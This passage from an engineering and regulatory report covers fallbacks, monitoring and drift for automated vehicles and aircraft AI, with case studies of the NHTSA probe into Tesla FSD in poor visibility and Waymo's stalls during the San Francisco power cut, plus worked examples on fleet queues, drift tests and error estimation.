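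A broader UN regulation covers automated driving systems in general, including driverless ones. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force, but will take effect six months after that notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating governments object.

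The regulation applies to cars, buses and goods vehicles, among others. It relies on the manufacturer's safety management system and on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence. A manufacturer can naturally explain in the safety case how the vehicle handles an ODD exit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* reports that late changes altered the fallback requirements. Anyone who worked from the April draft may therefore need to compare it with the final version.

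Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set specific EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The system must recognise the boundaries of its ODD and anticipate exits. At a boundary, it must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) analyses possible mismatches between the various regulations and proposes giving the ODD a central role in resolving them.

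The United States works differently. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects afterwards.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

One such investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision, using only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras' performance. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of that software, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents for analysis.

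It is hard to say whether fog and glare are inside the ODD of Tesla's FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, quotes Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and a company post that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether such statements match the system's design. If they do, fog and glare are inside the ODD, and FSD has to drive safely in them. If they don't, the monitor has to recognise when visibility is too poor. If FSD crashed because it failed to detect a vehicle in fog, engineers would need to fix how it drives in fog in the first case and the monitor in the second.

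In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or raised no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described limitations in its data that, in NHTSA's view, could have led to under-reporting.

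The response was to warn the driver, which works only if the driver has enough time to act. Suppose a driver at 30 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car travels 75 m before braking and another 75 m while braking, so the alert must come at least five seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle at its original speed. According to NHTSA's letter, the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene.

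A quieter alert may annoy drivers less, especially if false alarms are common, but it is also easier to miss. In the letter, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has also asked for counts of the monitor's correct and false alarms, and for the times between the first appearance of an obscurity, its detection, the alert and the system's disengagement. Those intervals are the time budget for this system, and any assessor of a similar product should ask for them.

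An engineering analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, though it is not a finding of a defect, Transport Topics reports. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on the crashes and driver alerts.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them in the city that day. A single dark signal was therefore inside the ODD, but the design had not allowed for hundreds of cars meeting dark signals at the same time.

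The cars recognised the dark traffic signals, but sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, the company detected some dark signals as early as noon. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to greatly exceed their usual number, and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., after the fleet as a whole had spent nearly an hour outside the conditions it was ready for.

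Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars resolved over 96% of these by driving on, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

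Waiting for confirmation was cautious for each car but unsafe for the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other traffic swerved around them. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others blocked fire crews, including the first crew at the substation fire that caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city acknowledges that its records cannot separate all of Waymo's effects from those of the power cut.

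Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said at a hearing in March 2026 that the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations. A fleet needs its own time budget, which has to include finishing trips and driving hundreds of cars to parking.

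The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not pause does not necessarily reduce the risk. Smith would also arguably classify a system that does this as Level 3, which relies on a person as its fallback, rather than Level 4, which must reach a safe state on its own. A minimum standard seems right for any fallback, and developers should have to show that the vehicle stops in a safe place and manner.

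### When many vehicles respond together

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when many vehicles use it at the same time, because they compete for the same road space, remote assistants or landing sites. If low sun forces ten air taxis to divert to a site with room for two, the other eight need another place to land before their batteries run out.

The size of a fleet can determine whether its assistants keep up with requests for help. Suppose that during a power cut each car asks for help after every 15 minutes of driving, and that each of 20 assistants can answer one request per minute. A fleet of 200 cars makes about 13 requests per minute, which the assistants can handle. A fleet of 800 would make about 53, so the queue grows until only 300 cars are still driving, because 300 cars make 20 requests per minute. The other 500 stand still for an average of 500/20 = 25 minutes per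 request.

| Cars | Assistants | Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 15 minutes | About 13 | About 1 minute |
| 800 | 20 | 15 minutes | 500 | 25 minutes |
| 800 | 40 | 15 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 800 | 20 | 30 minutes | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 20 | 60 minutes | About 13 | About 1 minute |

These figures are invented, but Waymo's experience was similar. The company has said that its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, but according to SFCTA, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

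The calculation also leaves out ways a queue can get worse on its own. Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free the cars in a particular order. He also points out that a power cut could disable the mobile network, in which case no number of assistants would help.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having a power cut. Cars in a marked region don't have to ask for help at each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Marking regions corresponds to the last row of the table and is probably more effective than hiring, but it removes a human check from crossings where the car was unsure. Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars cross safely without the check. The fix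 also depends on marking the right region while communications still work. KQED reports another Waymo traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, which led a city supervisor to send the company another letter of inquiry.

A deadline in each car would provide some protection even without communications. If a car gets no answer within, say, 20 seconds, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross if its own sensors show that the way is clear. Otherwise, it could pull over at the nearest suitable place. It should decide before it enters the intersection, and it needs a rule for finding another place to pull over if a parked robotaxi already occupies the first.

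Developers also have to test the response of the whole fleet, since tests of single cars would not reveal the queue. San Francisco had some warning of the problem during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when its dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response. SFMTA now wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises with city agencies to test them. One useful exercise would be to assume that every car in a district stops at once with no mobile network, and measure how long the company takes to clear a route for an ambulance.

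## Recording, drift and changes to the ODD after release

Engineers need records to work out the cause of a problem after it happens, and to find problems that never triggered an alarm. Under Objective EXP-09, EASA expects the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the data that explain how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. Objective EXP-08 adds the results of the ODD, performance and confidence monitors to the recording.

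### Who uses the recordings

EASA distinguishes three uses, each with its own users and questions:

| Use | Who does it | Typical question | Crash-protected recorder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management | The airline or other operator | Do crews use the system safely, and do our precautions work? | Not needed |
| Continuing safety assessment | The company that obtained the approval | Does the system still perform as it did when we tested it? | Not needed |
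| Accident investigation | The official safety investigators | What sequence of events led to this accident? | Needed on an aircraft |

An airline might notice that crews often switch the runway detector off at one airport. The developer would then want to know whether images from that airport differ from the design data. Investigators need much more detail about a single flight. Their purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to decide which individuals were responsible. EASA allows one recorder to serve several uses, and often prefers the AI-based system to send its data to a separate recording system.

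The recordings also contain information about pilots. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, wants protection against commercial or punitive use of such data and asks for pilots' collective consent. It also wants any use to stay within the scope of the system as originally certified. That condition could prevent a developer from using the recordings to train a model for a wider ODD, so airlines and developers should settle before release whether such use is allowed.

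### What to record

EASA suggests that recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. The data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, along with the inputs and outputs during it and, where possible, before it. Accident investigators must also be able to tell when cooperation between the crew and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the crew's workstation.

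Storing every camera image takes a lot of space. An approach from three nautical miles at 70 m/s takes about 80 seconds, so a camera that takes ten images a second produces about 800 images. At 2 MB each, they take up 1.6 GB per approach, or 80 TB a year for an airline with 50,000 approaches. If the system instead stored 100 numbers for each image, such as its brightness, the box edges, the aircraft's position and the monitors' results, the airline would need about 16 GB a year.

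A sensible compromise is to store the numbers for every image and hold the last 30 seconds of full images in temporary memory. If an alarm goes off or a pilot switches the system off, the recorder should save those images permanently. It should also save a random sample, perhaps one image in 100. Without that sample, engineers would have no full images for studying errors that triggered no alarm and that the pilot didn't notice.

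An accurate reconstruction requires synchronized clocks, because a half-second difference between the camera and the positioning system misplaces an aircraft flying at 70 m/s by 35 m. Each record also needs the version numbers of the model, the monitors and the ODD, or engineers may compare a flight with limits that were not in force at the time.

### How drift differs from an unfamiliar input

A monitor can reject a single unfamiliar image as soon as it arrives. Drift is harder to notice because it spreads over many images, each of which may look ordinary. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define data drift as a significant change in distribution from the training data, which leaves the model working in a domain where nobody has properly evaluated it.

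Suppose the brightness of the design images of runways follows a bell curve with a mean of 120, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a standard deviation of 20. An image monitor rejects the darkest 1% and the brightest 1%. Over several months, dirt builds up on the camera windows and darkens every image by 10. The monitor now rejects 3.6% of images instead of 2%, even though all of them have changed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this kind of change. Engineers calculate the share of design images at or below each brightness level, do the same for the recorded images, and find the largest gap between the two:

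*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of design images with a brightness of *x* or less and *G*(*x*) the share of recorded ones. For the dirty windows, the comparison might look like this:

| Brightness | Design images at or below | Recorded images at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 95 | 11% | 23% | 12 points |
| 115 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
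| 135 | 77% | 89% | 12 points |
| 155 | 96% | 99% | 3 points |

The largest gap is 20 percentage points, so *D* = 0.20. With *n* design images and *m* recorded ones, chance alone produces a gap above

1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

in about 5% of comparisons. For 400 design images and 100 recorded ones, this limit is 0.15, and the test reports drift. With only 40 recorded images the limit would be 0.23, and the test would miss it.

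The formula assumes independent images, so engineers should take one from each approach rather than all 800. A December sample will be darker than design data from a whole year even if every camera is clean, so engineers should compare it with design images taken at similar sun heights. Repeated testing also causes false alarms, on average about one a month for an engineer who tests 20 parameters monthly at the 5% level.

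### When a significant difference is harmless

Large samples create the opposite problem, as they did for the chi-squared test of representativeness. With a million images in each sample, the limit falls to 0.0019. If the average brightness changed by 0.2 of a level, *D* would be about 0.004 and the test would almost certainly report drift, even though such a small change is unlikely to affect a runway detector.

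Engineers should therefore use the stability tests from before release to decide in advance how large a difference matters. Suppose those tests showed that the detector meets its requirement until images darken by about 8, which corresponds to a *D* of about 0.16. The engineers might investigate once *D* reaches 0.10, provided that the difference is too large to be chance. This gives them time to act before performance suffers.

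### Worse performance with the same inputs

A drift test on inputs can miss a decline in the system's performance because it examines only the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*). The correct answer for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), can also change. In collision avoidance, the best advice depends on what the other aircraft will do next. If many operators install equipment that makes their aircraft climb in response to a warning, advice to climb could become dangerous in encounters where it used to be right. The recorded altitude differences, vertical rates and times would look the same as before.

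A camera mounting that twists by 0.06° can cause a similar problem. Each box may still fit the runway in the image perfectly, and brightness and contrast stay the same. But the position software still uses the old camera angle, so at three nautical miles its estimate of the aircraft's sideways position is wrong by nearly 6 m.

Tests of one parameter at a time can also miss a change in how often conditions occur together. For example, after an airline adds a winter route, low sun and wet runways may coincide more often even though each is as common as before. Engineers can look for such changes by training a simple classifier to tell design records from operational ones. If it does no better than guessing on held-out records, the test has detected no difference, though a better classifier might.

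### Estimating errors without the right answers

The error rate is the most direct evidence of declining performance, but nobody labels images during a flight. Engineers can sometimes work out the correct labels later. Software can combine the runway's surveyed position with the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to calculate where the runway should appear in each image. The error in this reference, measured in pixels, grows as the aircraft approaches. If each pixel covers 0.02°, a 2 m error in the aircraft's position shifts the runway's calculated position in the image by about one pixel at 5 km but by nearly four at 1.5 km, so the reference could not verify a three-pixel requirement close to the runway.

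People can also label a sample, and they should sample accepted and rejected images separately. Take an invented year with a million images:

| | Images | Labelled | Wrong among those labelled | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejected | 20,000 | 500 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Monitor accepted | 980,000 | 5,000 | 2 | About 390 |

A team that reviewed only the alarms would miss the roughly 390 errors that reached the rest of the system, which are the dangerous ones. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two errors in 5,000. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.13%, so there could be over 1,200 undetected errors.

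Known error rates can give a faster estimate when only the mix of conditions has changed. In the earlier visibility example, the average miss rate was 0.077%, with 90%, 6% and 4% of approaches in the best, middle and worst visibility bands. If the airline's new routes change the shares to 80%, 10% and 10%, the expected average rises to 0.13%, above the 0.10% limit, even though the detector has not changed. The calculation assumes the error rate within each band has stayed the same, so it can't detect a twisted camera.

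Calibrated confidence scores offer a similar shortcut for estimating errors. If the detector reports 99.9% confidence for 9,000 images and 95% for another 1,000, engineers should expect 9 + 50 = 59 errors. But drift can make the scores miscalibrated as well as making the detector less accurate, so the estimate is least reliable after drift, when engineers need it most.

A second detector gives a firmer but limited result, a lower bound on error. Whenever two detectors give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 0.5% of images, their error rates add up to at least 0.5%, so one of them errs on at least 0.25%. Agreement proves much less, since both may make the same mistake. Labelling a random sample depends on the fewest assumptions of all these methods, and developers should budget for it even if they also use the others.

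### Deciding what to change

Hodge and colleagues expect developers to prepare an update strategy before deployment that sets out how to respond immediately to a monitor's alert, assess its impact and correct the problem. They also want the system to log any violation of its requirements that would invalidate the safety case.

Engineers can often identify the cause of a change from which aircraft it affects, where and when. If images have darkened on three aircraft out of 40, the cameras on those three are the likely cause. A change on every aircraft at one airport suggests new lighting or construction there, and a change across the fleet on the same day suggests a software update. Engineers should rule out sensor faults before they retrain anything, because a model trained on images from dirty cameras may perform well despite the dirt and hide the fault.

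Each remedy invalidates different parts of the evidence from design time:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or repair the sensor | A check that its readings match the design data again | Everything else |
| Install a different sensor | Data requirements, model tests, stability tests, monitor margins and thresholds | Most of the system's OD |
| Collect more data | Coverage and representativeness | Test results for the current model |
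| Retrain the model | All model tests, including those on the aircraft's computer, and thresholds for any monitor that reads the model's signals | The ODD's limits and the rules that check them |
| Narrow the ODD | The comparison with the OD, the alarm limits, the average error rate, and the fallback for the excluded conditions | Results for regions that remain, unless the developers chose the new limit to exclude failures |
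| Widen the ODD | Validation of the new limits, plus data, tests, monitoring and fallbacks for the added conditions | Results for the old region, if the model and sensors are unchanged |

Retraining a network changes the features it produces, so the average stored in a Mahalanobis monitor is no longer valid, even if the monitor's code and the ODD have not changed.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that retraining after drift also requires change management for the ODD, which is expensive and slow. EASA's definition of an ODD includes the distribution of values within the limits, so a lasting shift from midday to evening flights changes the ODD even if every limit stays the same. Developers should record the new distribution and repeat the checks that depend on it, but they may not need to reopen every limit.

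Narrowing the ODD is usually the fastest response. An airline can stop using the detector in low sun tomorrow if the fallback can handle those approaches, whereas collecting data, retraining and testing may take months. The developers can widen the ODD again once they have the evidence.

### Waymo's expansion onto freeways

On 12 November 2025, Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had begun driverless freeway rides for employees in Phoenix in early 2024. Waymo said at the launch that critical events are rarer on freeways, so ordinary driving offers few chances to see how the cars handle them. It therefore supplemented driving on public roads with closed-course tests and simulation.

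Starting with employees was a sensible way to widen an ODD, and closed courses suit events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. However, this evidence describes how Waymo tested the cars more than how well they performed. Waymo's peer-reviewed crash comparison from 2025 covered 56.7 million driverless miles on surface streets, so it cannot show how the cars behave at freeway speeds, where they have to detect obstacles from much farther away and stopping in a lane is a far more dangerous fallback.

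Direct evidence about deaths would take a long time to collect. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, counting all roads. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would need about 250 million freeway miles without a death to show a rate lower than this with 95% confidence. It would need even more to show a lower rate than human drivers have on freeways, which are safer per mile than other roads. Less serious crashes are more common, so they could be compared sooner. An assessor should ask for freeway miles and crashes separately, because adding them to the much larger totals from city streets could hide a poor result on freeways.

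### Models that keep learning in service

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models "frozen" at approval. It excludes online learning, in which a model keeps changing during operation. EASA's 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, has the same restriction. EASA told Halldale that it wants innovation to proceed within manageable safety boundaries, so developers should train offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change that others can audit. Monitoring in service would show when a change is necessary.

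The testing burden makes this restriction hard to avoid. If 200 aircraft each updated their own detector after every landing, the airline would have 200 different, untested models within a day. With a limit of 1 failure in 100,000, each model would need about 300,000 tests. The models would also lack reliable labels. A detector that learned from its own bounding boxes could reinforce its mistakes, and one that adapted to a dirty window might perform worse once the window was clean.

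The best argument for online learning is that a frozen model can become outdated while its replacement waits for approval. Developers can shorten the wait by running the new model alongside the approved one and recording its outputs without letting them affect the flight. This tests the new model in real operation, and it takes over only after it passes.

Later proposals do not appear to have relaxed the rule. NPA 2025-07 keeps it "at this stage", according to EASA's comments to Halldale. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer can do this training in a simulator and freeze the result before approval, so it does not require learning in service. EASA does not mention learning in service among the additions in its June 2026 announcement.
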